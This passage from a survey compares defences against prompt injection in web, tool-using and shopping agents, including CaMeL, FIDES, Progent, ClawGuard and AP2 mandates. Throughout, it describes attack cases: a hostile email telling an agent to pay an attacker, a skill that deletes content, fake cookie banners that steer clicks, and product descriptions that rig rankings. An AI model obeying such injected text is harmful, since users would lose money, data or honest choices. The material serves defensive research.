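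A separate check shows that such losses come from blocking elements the agent should be allowed to use. A security expert labelled 20 WebArena pages by hand, at about an hour per page, and Villa and colleagues compared the results with labels from six models. The expert agreed with 98.7% of what the most cautious model, GPT-5.4 nano, allowed, but the model also blocked about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. A more permissive model would give the agent more freedom but let through more mistakes, so the tradeoff of an allow-list also applies within a single page.

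Prismata also handles only text. An agent that works from screenshots could read an instruction inside a product photo, and the current version wouldn't remove it.

### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

Prismata lets the agent read Eve's review if the task requires reviews. Nikolić and colleagues hide all such text from the agent and show a labelled placeholder instead. To learn something about a review, the agent asks a second model that can do nothing except answer. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed set of options, so the agent can learn that a review is positive without seeing Eve's instruction.

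Nikolić and colleagues tested this defence on a harder version of WASP. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the attack, disguised most of the attacks as notes from the user, and had another model rewrite attacks that failed. These attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 and never succeeded when the text was hidden. Without an attack, the agent completed every task whether or not the text was hidden, though the tasks only involved posting a short comment. Because these attacks take place within GitLab, the result is better evidence for limits inside a site than Prismata's pop-ups are.

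The restriction on answers makes the agent somewhat less useful. Among 41 types of GitLab task, the agent gave up on four because they required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. It could complete them if the user read and approved the text first. On ten test websites that the researchers built, hiding the text didn't reduce the completion rate, but it made tasks between 5% and 84% more expensive.

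Someone also has to mark which parts of a page come from strangers. Nikolić and colleagues did this by hand for three sites, using 15 to 30 short rules per site, which is far less work than mapping every action. A language model can also write the rules from a copy of the page with all the text removed. It missed none of the kinds of untrusted content on Reddit, but it missed about one in fifteen on Booking.com and one in ten on GitLab. When the researchers deliberately left just one element unmarked in the WASP test, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%.

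All of this assumes that the site's owner is honest, because a malicious owner can put the attack in the part of the page that the defence trusts. Prismata makes the same assumption. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their method on an allow-list of trusted domains and relying on less certain defences, such as trained resistance, everywhere else. An agent could then visit an unfamiliar shop, but it would have weaker protection there than on Amazon or GitLab.

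### False information that breaks no rule

Even a one-word answer can be false. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a colleague with the username stefan01 to a project. The agent searches for "stefan" and asks the second model whether the first result is the right person. Nikolić and colleagues point out that an attacker could register a name such as "stefan_i_am_the_right_person" to trick the model into answering yes. The agent would then give the attacker access to the project through an action the user had requested. The attacker would have to guess the task and the search term in advance, which makes this attack much harder than posting a hostile comment. The software could also check all the search results and raise an alarm if more than one appeared to match.

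Fake reviews are easier to produce, and they need no permissions beyond those of Alice's task. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites earlier tests in which changes to ratings, product order and short persuasive texts greatly shifted what shopping agents chose. CELLMATE could cap the price of the bow tie, but it cannot detect that the reviews are false.

Hiding the text limits how much one review can affect the overall result. In the design by Nikolić and colleagues, the second model reads each review separately. If Eve's review contains an instruction to treat all reviews of competing products as negative, it affects only how the model reads her own review. To change the overall result, she would have to post enough false reviews to outweigh the genuine ones.

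## Permissions set for each task in tool-using agents

Before software can limit what a browser agent does within a page, someone has to map the site's requests or mark the text that strangers wrote. Agents that use defined tools need less preparation. A tool such as "send email" has one purpose and labelled inputs (recipient, subject, body), so a rule can allow emails to one address and block all others. A click, by contrast, specifies only a position on the screen. Several research teams have used this difference to replace a fixed list of allowed tools with permissions that software determines for each task.

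### The tasks and attacks in AgentDojo

Most of these teams tested their designs on AgentDojo, which has four simulated environments.

| Environment | Tools | A user's task | An attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 24 | Count today's appointments | Send a Facebook security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | Invite Dora, whose email address is on her website | Send Alice a phishing link |
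| Travel | 28 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | Pay the bill in a text file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

The attacker can't change the user's request, so Debenedetti and colleagues put the hostile instruction inside text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. Their most effective attack was worded as an important message from the user, with an instruction to do the attacker's task first. Ordinary code then checks the simulated inbox or bank account to determine whether the attack worked. A language model would be less reliable for this check because the injection could fool it too.

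With GPT-4o in 2024, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, probably because attackers controlled much of the text the agent read. No attack got the agent to both book the expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, though the agent often did one of the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version of the benchmark, with more than 900 pairings of task and attack, up from 629, so results from different years may not cover the same tests.

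### Three ways to pay an emailed invoice

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find the plumber's latest invoice in her email and pay the amount it states to the plumber's saved bank account. Eve has sent Alice an email titled "Invoice" that tells the agent to transfer $2,000 to Eve. An ordinary agent reads Eve's email along with the other search results, so her text can influence what it does next.

CaMeL, introduced in 2025, has one model write the whole plan from Alice's request alone. The plan is a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the amount due and pays it to the saved account. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the amount. An interpreter runs the program line by line and tracks where each value came from. Eve's instruction reaches only the second model, and the program has no line that pays her.

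She might still trick that model into returning $2,000 instead of $180, and Alice would then overpay the plumber. CaMeL's records allow for a rule against this, such as requiring the amount to come from an email the plumber sent.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, so the user's request is labeled trusted and the body of an email untrusted. The other records who may read the data, which for an email means its sender and recipients. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it.

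FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must be based only on trusted data. A tool call that sends data out must either meet the same condition or send the data only to people allowed to read it.

The planning model in FIDES picks one step at a time without automatically seeing what the tools return. When the search finds the invoice, FIDES stores the untrusted text under a name and shows the planner only the name. The planner has a second model extract the amount, which FIDES also stores, and then calls the payment tool with the stored amount. The rule permits the payment because the decision to pay is based on Alice's request. If the planner reads the email, FIDES treats every later decision as untrusted and blocks the payment.

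*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. A model reads Alice's request and writes the first rules, which might let the agent read email and pay any amount to the plumber's account. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent gets more information, the model can propose changes, such as limiting the payment to $180 once the invoice arrives. A solver, a program that compares the rules logically, then checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. Progent applies stricter rules automatically, but looser ones need approval. If Eve's email causes the model to propose allowing payments to her account, the solver will classify the change as looser.

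The solver can't check whether a stricter rule is correct. Eve's text might lead the model to allow only a payment of exactly $2,000. Because that rule is stricter than "any amount", Progent would apply it automatically. Eve wouldn't receive the money, but Progent would block the correct payment of $180.

### Results from 2025 and since

The table compares each design with an undefended agent on GPT-4o. The FIDES completion rates are unweighted averages across the four AgentDojo environments. CaMeL's figures come from AgentDyn, a harder benchmark from Li and colleagues, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for the other two designs.

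| Design and benchmark | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Tasks completed with no attack, undefended | Tasks completed with no attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo (2025) | 152 attacks | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Progent, AgentDojo (2025) | 39.9% | 1.0% | – | About the same as undefended |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn (2026) | 37.8% | 0% | 53.3% | 0% |

FIDES stopped every attack because of its rules about labels. With the rules switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted text and acting on it. Hiding untrusted text from the planner mainly preserves usefulness. When Costa and colleagues applied the same rules to an ordinary agent that reads everything, it completed only 42% of tasks. Under attack, FIDES completed about 50%, while the undefended agent fell from 84% to 72%.

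Some of FIDES's failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored data or read something it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%. A few successes were luck. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent noticed a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description, and AgentDojo counted the task as complete.

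Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a run in which the software automatically approved every looser rule, to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% when the first rules stayed fixed for the whole task, so most of the protection came from rules that a model had written before the agent read anything hostile. When a person reviewed the first rules and every looser one, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, probably partly because Shi and colleagues had allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

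On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task required. A model writing the rules can't reliably tell such tools apart unless someone tells it which ones to trust.

The attack rates from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt AgentDojo's attacks for OpenClaw, a widely used framework for running agents. None of the 194 attack scenarios succeeded on undefended agents running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at most 3.1% succeeded on any of three weaker models. A defence has almost nothing left to prevent on that test, so it is now easier to measure how many tasks it stops agents from completing than how much protection it adds.

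Dropping permissions at the end of a task also leaves the agent open to an attack that AgentDojo doesn't test. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that if the agent remembers earlier tasks, an injection can tell it to wait until the user assigns a task that requires the tool the attack needs. Eve's email could stay in the agent's memory until Alice next asks it to pay someone. Clearing the memory between tasks would prevent this, but the agent would also forget useful information.

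### Steps that nobody could plan

Now suppose the plumber's email contains no amount, only a link to a new billing site and instructions for logging in. CaMeL's program has no line for visiting that site, so the task fails. FIDES would let the planner read the email but then block the payment. Progent could add the billing site to its rules if Alice approved. That is the most useful of the three responses, but an email from Eve linking to a fake billing site would produce the same request for approval.

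AgentDyn consists largely of such tasks, which helps explain why CaMeL completed none of them. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, and an agent that ignores every instruction it finds can't finish a task that depends on one.

AgentDojo has fewer tasks of this kind, but the number depends on the definition. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks, most of them in banking and Slack, as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Li and colleagues counted only six that require a change of plan. The counts probably differ because an agent can plan for some discoveries in advance. For example, a program can include both possible outcomes of "If an email asks for a meeting, create a calendar event."

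FIDES handles such a task much as Nikolić and colleagues' defence handles reviews. The second model answers yes or no, and a rule can let the planner see that answer, which carries the same risk of being false.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that control a whole computer by clicking and typing, to test how much can be planned in advance. The planner doesn't know which windows are open or what will appear after a click, so it writes a program full of checks. The program might use a second model to check whether a cookie banner is visible, then close the banner if it is or go straight to the search box if it isn't. The second model describes the screen and supplies the coordinates for each click, but it can't add steps to the program.

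These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps in a program are fallbacks that never run. The agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with the extra checks, compared with 11 without them.

The main results come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure is based on 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt.

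The first-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience. Choosing the best of five attempts requires a reliable way to recognise the right result, and four wrong attempts at editing a spreadsheet or sending an email could do damage. The undefended agent could take only 15 steps per task, which lowered its score from a published 58.1% to 37.7%. The 109 tasks are therefore probably among the shorter ones, and a fixed plan might do worse on the rest.

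With the defence, a small open model called UI-TARS completed 15% of the 339 tasks that software could grade on a single attempt, slightly fewer than the roughly 18% it completed undefended. The comparison in which it appears to improve by 19% gives the protected agent three attempts.

FIDES did about as well on the same kind of task, but it calls its planner after every step and used almost 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The adapted CaMeL used about twice as many as the undefended agent.

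An agent with a fixed plan can still be tricked into clicking the wrong thing. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, because most plans include a step for closing cookie banners. The second model supplied the fake banner's coordinates, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught some fake banners but missed those in a more flexible advertising format. A subtler attack changed an advertisement's pixels and got past even the strictest check, in which a second vision model reviewed each click.

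An attacker who steers the plan this way can use only the actions already in it. A plan for changing a font offers little to exploit, but a plan for booking a hotel includes entering payment details. The tests also left out CaMeL's rules about where data may go, because such rules are hard to apply to clicks.

### Turning websites into tools

In *Position: Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue that websites should offer agents documented functions, such as "search products" or "add to cart", to use instead of clicking. A model writes a complete program from those functions before it sees any of the site's content, and an interpreter runs the program. Other models may read reviews or classify comments during the run, but they only return values to the program.

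To estimate how many tasks would fit, six annotators sorted 860 tasks from WebArena, the benchmark on which Villa and Tan tested their defence. The annotators judged that 81% of the tasks needed only a fixed program, and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret content within that program, for example to find dissatisfied customers. They judged that no task needed a new plan partway through.

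This is much more optimistic than CaMeL's result on AgentDyn because nobody ran an agent on the 860 tasks and the annotators assumed that every site offered a complete set of functions. The existing functions of WebArena's forum software support only 33% of its 129 tasks. WebArena also uses a few known sites, so the annotators never had to consider a site that the agent discovers during the task.

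Someone could build the missing functions by automating the site's buttons, but they would have to repair them whenever the site changed. If a model writes the functions after looking at the live site, a hostile review there could corrupt them. A corrupted "get reviews" function might send data to an attacker in every later task, even if each task's program were sound. Piet and colleagues therefore want people or strict automated checks to approve the functions before they are used.

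Fixed programs also handle small surprises poorly. In one example, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description doesn't include the word "tracker". An ordinary agent would notice and try a broader search, but a fixed program succeeds only if its author included a retry. Piet and colleagues accept that ordinary agents are better for exploration, for sites that change often, and for tasks that span many sites, some of which have no prepared functions. Those are mostly the tasks for which people want the open web.

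For such cases, they suggest that the program stop and report the error, or that the user approve a switch to an ordinary agent with fewer powers, such as read-only access. An automatic switch would be dangerous, because an attacker could cause an error on purpose to trigger the switch to the less protected agent.

### ClawGuard and the wildcard

ClawGuard, the defence that Zhao and colleagues built for OpenClaw, keeps the ordinary agent and gives it a new allow-list for each task. Before the agent uses any tool, a model reads the user's request and writes lists of permitted and forbidden network addresses, files and commands. The user can edit these lists. Some prohibitions, such as reading the computer's stored login keys, apply regardless of the lists. If an action matches neither list, ClawGuard asks the user.

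In Zhao and colleagues' example, a user wants a summary of three blog posts from one web address, saved in a reports folder. The lists allow that address, that folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. One post contains an instruction to upload the user's private login key. ClawGuard blocks the upload both because the task doesn't need shell commands and because the key is always off limits. The agent then saves the summary without having interrupted the user.

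Such a list works because the user named the address. If Alice asks for the best small hotel in Porto, no model can list the hotels' sites in advance. ClawGuard instructs the model to enter an asterisk, meaning any address, when the task needs unrestricted access. The network allow-list then blocks almost nothing, and it permits connections to Eve's server as well as to a hotel's.

The limits on files and commands still apply, so Eve couldn't get Alice's login keys. But the agent already has the passport number that Alice supplied for the booking. ClawGuard removes secrets with recognisable formats, such as cloud access keys, from outgoing requests, but its default patterns don't include passport numbers. For the most open-ended tasks, a per-task list therefore protects the computer better than it protects what the user has told the agent. A check like OpenAI's on individual web addresses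 could prevent some of these leaks.

Leaving out the asterisk brings back the usual drawback of an allow-list. An agent comparing ten hotels on ten unlisted sites would have to ask for approval ten times. In the usefulness tests, Zhao and colleagues counted any task that needed more than three approvals as a failure. The table shows how many of the tasks completed by an undefended agent were still completed with ClawGuard, averaged over five models.

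| Kind of task | No approvals allowed | Up to three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Operating system | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% |

Task completion fell most on web tasks, even though WebArena's sites are few and known in advance. On the real web, agents would probably need more approvals or more wildcards in their permission lists. Better models wrote better lists. With no approvals, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its completed tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%.

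The security results come from runs that rejected every request for approval, so they correspond to the 87.4%, not the 95.1%. They are most informative for attacks hidden in tool descriptions and in skills, which are files of instructions that users download to teach an agent a task. Across the five models, agents using ClawGuard prevented 86.7% of skill attacks, compared with 56.7% for undefended agents. Some of the attacks that still worked broke no rule about tools. One skill for editing documents contained an instruction, presented as company policy, to delete paragraphs that mentioned climate or diversity. The user had asked for edits, so the agent already had permission to make them.

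### Approvals as a third measure

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparing completion rates can be unfair to strict defences. A defended agent usually has to finish without help, because its rules block forbidden actions outright. The undefended agent it is compared with acts freely, although real products often make such an agent ask before each consequential action. Counting those interruptions would show a benefit of strict defences that completion rates don't measure.

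They therefore propose measuring autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can take safely without a person's approval. In practice, they use two figures. One is the total number of approvals across all the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each:

completion at *k* = (tasks completed with *k* approvals or fewer) ÷ (all tasks)

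The agent works entirely alone when *k* = 0, and the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate when *k* has no limit. ClawGuard's two columns show a version of this measure at *k* = 0 and *k* = 3.

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner takes the rules into account to avoid breaking them. They tested four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. The agents completed similar shares of tasks when approvals were unlimited.

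| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when an action breaks a label rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels make the agent more useful, because it can show that many actions are safe without asking for approval. Results were more mixed with o4-mini, a slightly newer model, where Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

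On WASP, the benchmark of attacks on GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. The ordinary agent needed between one and four approvals per task on average, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model, apparently because hostile text no longer confused its planner. On Reddit with o3-mini, completion rose from 25% to 58%.

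WASP is an easy test of autonomy because its users ask only for a comment or an upvote, and the agent can do both without reading what strangers wrote. But an agent choosing a hotel from its reviews has to take in some of that text, even if only through a second model's answers about it.

Prudentia avoids many approval requests by asking about data instead of actions. Suppose a colleague emails Alice a list of ten jobs. An agent that treats the email as untrusted has to ask before each job, while Prudentia can ask Alice once to vouch for the email and then do all ten. That single approval is a bigger decision. If Eve has slipped in the seventh job, Alice has to spot it in the email, because the agent won't ask again before doing it.

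Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject every harmful request, but Anthropic's study of permission prompts contradicts this. They also count approvals only in runs without attacks, so a low count measures how rarely an agent interrupts its user, but not how carefully the user answers. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it show the labels and where the data came from.

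## Shopping agents and payment protocols

Agents are getting more ways to spend money. In the study of developers' tools, Stein counted 46 public servers with payment tools in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many of the tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

Some companies let an agent buy only from merchants enrolled in a scheme, so the enrolled merchants form an allow-list. Others let the agent shop more widely but limit what it may buy and how much it may spend.

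### One bow tie, two kinds of limit

Suppose Alice asks an agent to buy her a silk bow tie for at most $40, including delivery.

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, handled purchases like this through enrolled merchants. It used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of rules that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe for passing orders and payments between an AI assistant and a shop. Fortune (2025) reports that the feature started with US sellers on Etsy and was due to extend to more than a million merchants on Shopify, which supplies software for online shops. Alice's purchase would go like this:

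1. Enrolled merchants supply data about their products, and ChatGPT finds a suitable tie for $34.
2. ChatGPT asks the merchant's system for the full price, which is $39 with delivery.
3. Alice checks the order and confirms it.
4. A payment company issues a token that stands in for her card number. Only this merchant can charge it, and only up to $39.
5. The merchant accepts the order, charges the token and sends the tie.

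If Eve stole the token, she couldn't charge it at her own shop, and a hijacked agent couldn't use it to buy a $400 watch. But the agent also can't buy from a tie maker who has a small website and never enrolled, even if that maker sells the best tie for the price.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead relies on mandates, which are signed records of what Alice has authorised. Her agent could compare ties at many shops, including some that nobody had approved in advance. Once it chooses a tie, Alice signs the exact order, and the merchant checks her signature before taking payment.

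With AP2, an agent can buy only from shops whose software can check a mandate. A payment card with a $40 limit would work at any shop that takes cards, but the bank enforcing the limit normally sees only the shop and the amount, so a hijacked agent could spend the $40 on something the user didn't ask for. A more precise limit needs more cooperation from the shop, which brings back part of the enrolment problem.

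| What Eve tries | Enrolled merchants and a limited token | Mandates signed by Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the agent to buy from her unenrolled shop | Blocked | Blocked only if her shop can't handle mandates or Alice rejects the order |
| Raises the price after Alice approves | Blocked above the token's limit | Blocked, because the order no longer matches what Alice signed |
| Swaps the tie for a cheaper one in the order after Alice approves | The token's limits don't prevent it | Blocked, for the same reason |
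| Gets the agent to recommend her tie before Alice approves | Works if Eve has enrolled | Works |

### What became of Instant Checkout

Few Shopify merchants joined. When OpenAI pulled back from the feature in March 2026, the news site The Information reported that about a dozen were using it, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30. Both figures are a tiny share of Shopify's millions of merchants, but they exclude Etsy's sellers and Walmart.

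OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the change to a lack of flexibility in the first version of Instant Checkout. ChatGPT now focuses on helping people find products, and merchants use their own checkouts, on their websites or in apps they build inside ChatGPT. However, TechInformed reported after the change that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

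The best available figure suggests that this had causes other than the narrow allow-list, though the list probably played some part. If only 30 shops can take an order, most searches end with a product that the agent can't buy, so shoppers have little reason to get into the habit of buying through it and merchants have little reason to enrol.

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025. Search Engine Land's *Walmart* reports that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high inside ChatGPT as when people clicked through to Walmart's website. A shortage of merchants can't explain this gap, because these shoppers had already found a product from an enrolled merchant.

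The comparison has a weakness of its own. Shoppers chose whether to click through, or the product decided it for them, so the two groups may have differed in what they wanted and how ready they were to buy. Even so, there are several plausible reasons for a real difference:

- At launch, Instant Checkout handled only one item per purchase, according to Marketing Dive. Someone buying milk, bread and detergent would have had to check out three times.
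- The product data often didn't show which stock a merchant meant to sell through ChatGPT. Forrester mentions sold-out items and products that merchants had never intended to offer there.
- Payments involve a lot of compliance work. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system for collecting state sales taxes.
- People may simply not have wanted it. In a March 2026 survey by Forrester, regular users of AI assistants in three countries reported completing purchases there less than any other use.

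Merchants also want to keep control of the sale. A standard checkout inside another company's product leaves little room for loyalty programmes or personal recommendations. Sephora's ChatGPT app includes both, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

Instant Checkout is therefore weak evidence about how much narrow coverage limits a shopping agent's usefulness. Measuring that would require knowing how often shoppers tried to buy something and couldn't because the seller hadn't enrolled. OpenAI hasn't published that number, or a rate of successful attacks on the feature.

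The episode suggests that lists grow larger when merchants can join without doing any work. Merchants on Shopify now appear in ChatGPT's product results automatically because Shopify passes on their data, so browsing can cover millions of shops. Target, Best Buy and other large retailers have also connected their product data. The checkout needed work from each merchant and reached a few dozen at most.

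The result resembles the full design for Chrome, where an agent may read many sites but act on few. ChatGPT can compare ties from a wide range of shops, and Alice pays for the one she wants herself. A hijacked assistant could recommend a bad tie but couldn't buy it. The tradeoff is that the agent no longer completes the purchase for her.

Enrolment can also affect which shops a user sees. OpenAI said at launch that products with Instant Checkout got no preference in the results. But Marketing Dive reports that when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. An enrolled shop could therefore appear above a cheaper one that hadn't joined.

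### The three mandates

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes how a purchase works under AP2 when the user is present. The user approves and signs three mandates in turn.

| Mandate | What it records | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | What Alice wants to buy | Whether the order fits the terms she set |
| Cart Mandate | The exact items, price and delivery details | Whether anyone has changed the order since she approved it |
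| Payment Mandate | Permission to pay this merchant | Whether she authorised this payment |

A digital signature makes these checks possible. Alice's device holds a private key and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from her key and that the text is unchanged. If Eve alters a price from $39 to $390 after Alice has signed, the signature no longer matches, and the merchant should refuse the order.

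Four pieces of software take part in the purchase. A shopping agent talks to Alice and writes down what she wants, and a merchant agent offers products and prices. A credentials provider, which works like a digital wallet, supplies her address and payment details. The merchant's payment processor verifies the signed Payment Mandate and may ask for a one-time passcode before it moves the money. If Alice later disputes the purchase, the mandates are evidence of what she approved.

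AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away, such as concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Nobody reviews the cart, so the Intent Mandate that Alice signed beforehand has to contain the limits. Wording it raises the same problem as writing an allow-list. If the mandate asked for "a bow tie, at most $40", Eve could sell the agent a $3 tie for $40. Specifying a navy silk tie from one of three named shops would prevent that, but it would also rule out a better tie from a fourth.

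Software can enforce some of these conditions much more reliably than others. Ordinary code can compare a price with a cap, or a shop's identity with a list. It can't easily check that a tie is the best-reviewed one available, because that depends on which reviews the agent read and which products it rejected. Attackers have the most reason to target those reviews and the agent's comparison of products.

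### Attacks that leave the signature valid

Debi and colleagues built a working shopping system to test this. Its four agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model from 2025. In every run of the main experiment, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

In the Branded Whisper attack, a dishonest merchant hides an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten runs. In ten runs without the attack, it never put an irrelevant product at the top. Six of the ten manipulated rankings clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. The merchant needs no access to keys, signatures or payment systems, because the attack takes place before anyone signs.

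Ten runs is a small test, since an attack with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time. The test also measured rankings, not sales. The user would see the cart before signing it and might notice the wrong brand. A slightly worse shoe at a slightly higher price would be much harder to spot, because the cart doesn't show the products the agent didn't choose.

In the second attack, Vault Whisper, a malicious user asks the system for other customers' stored details. The attack exposed another account's data in two of ten runs, and in three more the system made a partial attempt to get it. In one typical failure, the agent accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's details without checking again.

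This is a fault in how the test system controlled access, and it is little evidence about the mandates themselves. A wallet company could use ordinary code to confirm who is logged in before releasing any data, so that a clever prompt would make no difference. Debi and colleagues recommend such checks outside the model, along with filters for injected text. They tested neither, so it is unknown how much these defences would reduce the attacks or how many legitimate purchases they would interrupt.

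A signature also can't prove that the seller is honest. If Eve describes a polyester tie as silk, Alice's signed cart will accurately record an order for a silk tie. The mandate might help Alice get a refund, but it won't prevent the sale.

A signature also doesn't show that Alice looked carefully at what she signed. Under AP2, she approves the intent, the cart and the payment, while Chrome's agent is supposed to pause once before a purchase. Three approvals give her more chances to notice a problem, but she may also get used to clicking through them, as Anthropic's paid testers did with permission prompts.

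### Manipulation in a simulated market

The ten runs in *Whispers of Wealth* involve one buyer and one kind of attack. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one.

The smaller version of the market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. All of them are fictional. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants between one and three items and one or two extras, such as live music, and has no use for an offer that lacks any of them. The researchers score each purchase with a simple formula:

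utility = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the offer includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas costs $10 on average, the value is $20. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant with the live music they wanted gains $11. A customer who pays $7 at one without it loses $7, so the cheapest offer can be the worst choice.

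To test whether customers' agents could be manipulated, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. Three used tricks familiar from advertising: false awards, invented customer reviews, and scare stories about food poisoning elsewhere. Two used prompt injection. The milder one instructed the agents to always choose that business, while the stronger one imitated an emergency alert and claimed that the business's rivals were closed or under criminal investigation.

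Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, typically averaging fewer than one of three possible payments to the manipulative business. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 1.6 when a restaurant used the stronger injection. Injections often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models to the attacker. False awards and invented reviews also worked on the small models.

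In *Whispers of Wealth*, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the hidden instruction every time. The difference between this result and that of Bansal and colleagues suggests that the 100% rate depends heavily on the particular system and on what counts as success. Bansal and colleagues counted payments, and their agents could question several businesses before choosing. A merchant or bank would have to test its own set-up to know its risk.

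Every seller in the simulation had registered with the marketplace, so an allow-list of registered sellers would have blocked none of this. Registration helps mainly after a seller cheats, because the marketplace can expel the business and may know who runs it. On the open web, Eve can close one shop and open another under a new name.

Agents also made poor choices when nobody was trying to deceive them. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. The models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this by replying faster than its rivals, which breaks no rule and which a filter would not detect.

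This bias may help explain why the study's agents made worse purchases when they saw 100 search results instead of three. In the larger restaurant market, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the wider choice didn't improve its purchases.

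So a wider choice of shops doesn't necessarily help the user, and a short list might even help a weak agent, depending on how the shops are chosen. In another condition, each agent received only the three businesses that best matched the customer's request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the best possible result. An allow-list of enrolled merchants, however, selects shops because they have joined a scheme, whether or not they stock what Alice wants. Searching widely and then narrowing the results to a few good matches would serve her better.

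These models are more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Newer agents may compare offers more carefully, though this hasn't been shown in a market like this one. The simulation is also easier than real shopping in one respect, because its customers state exactly what they need.

### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

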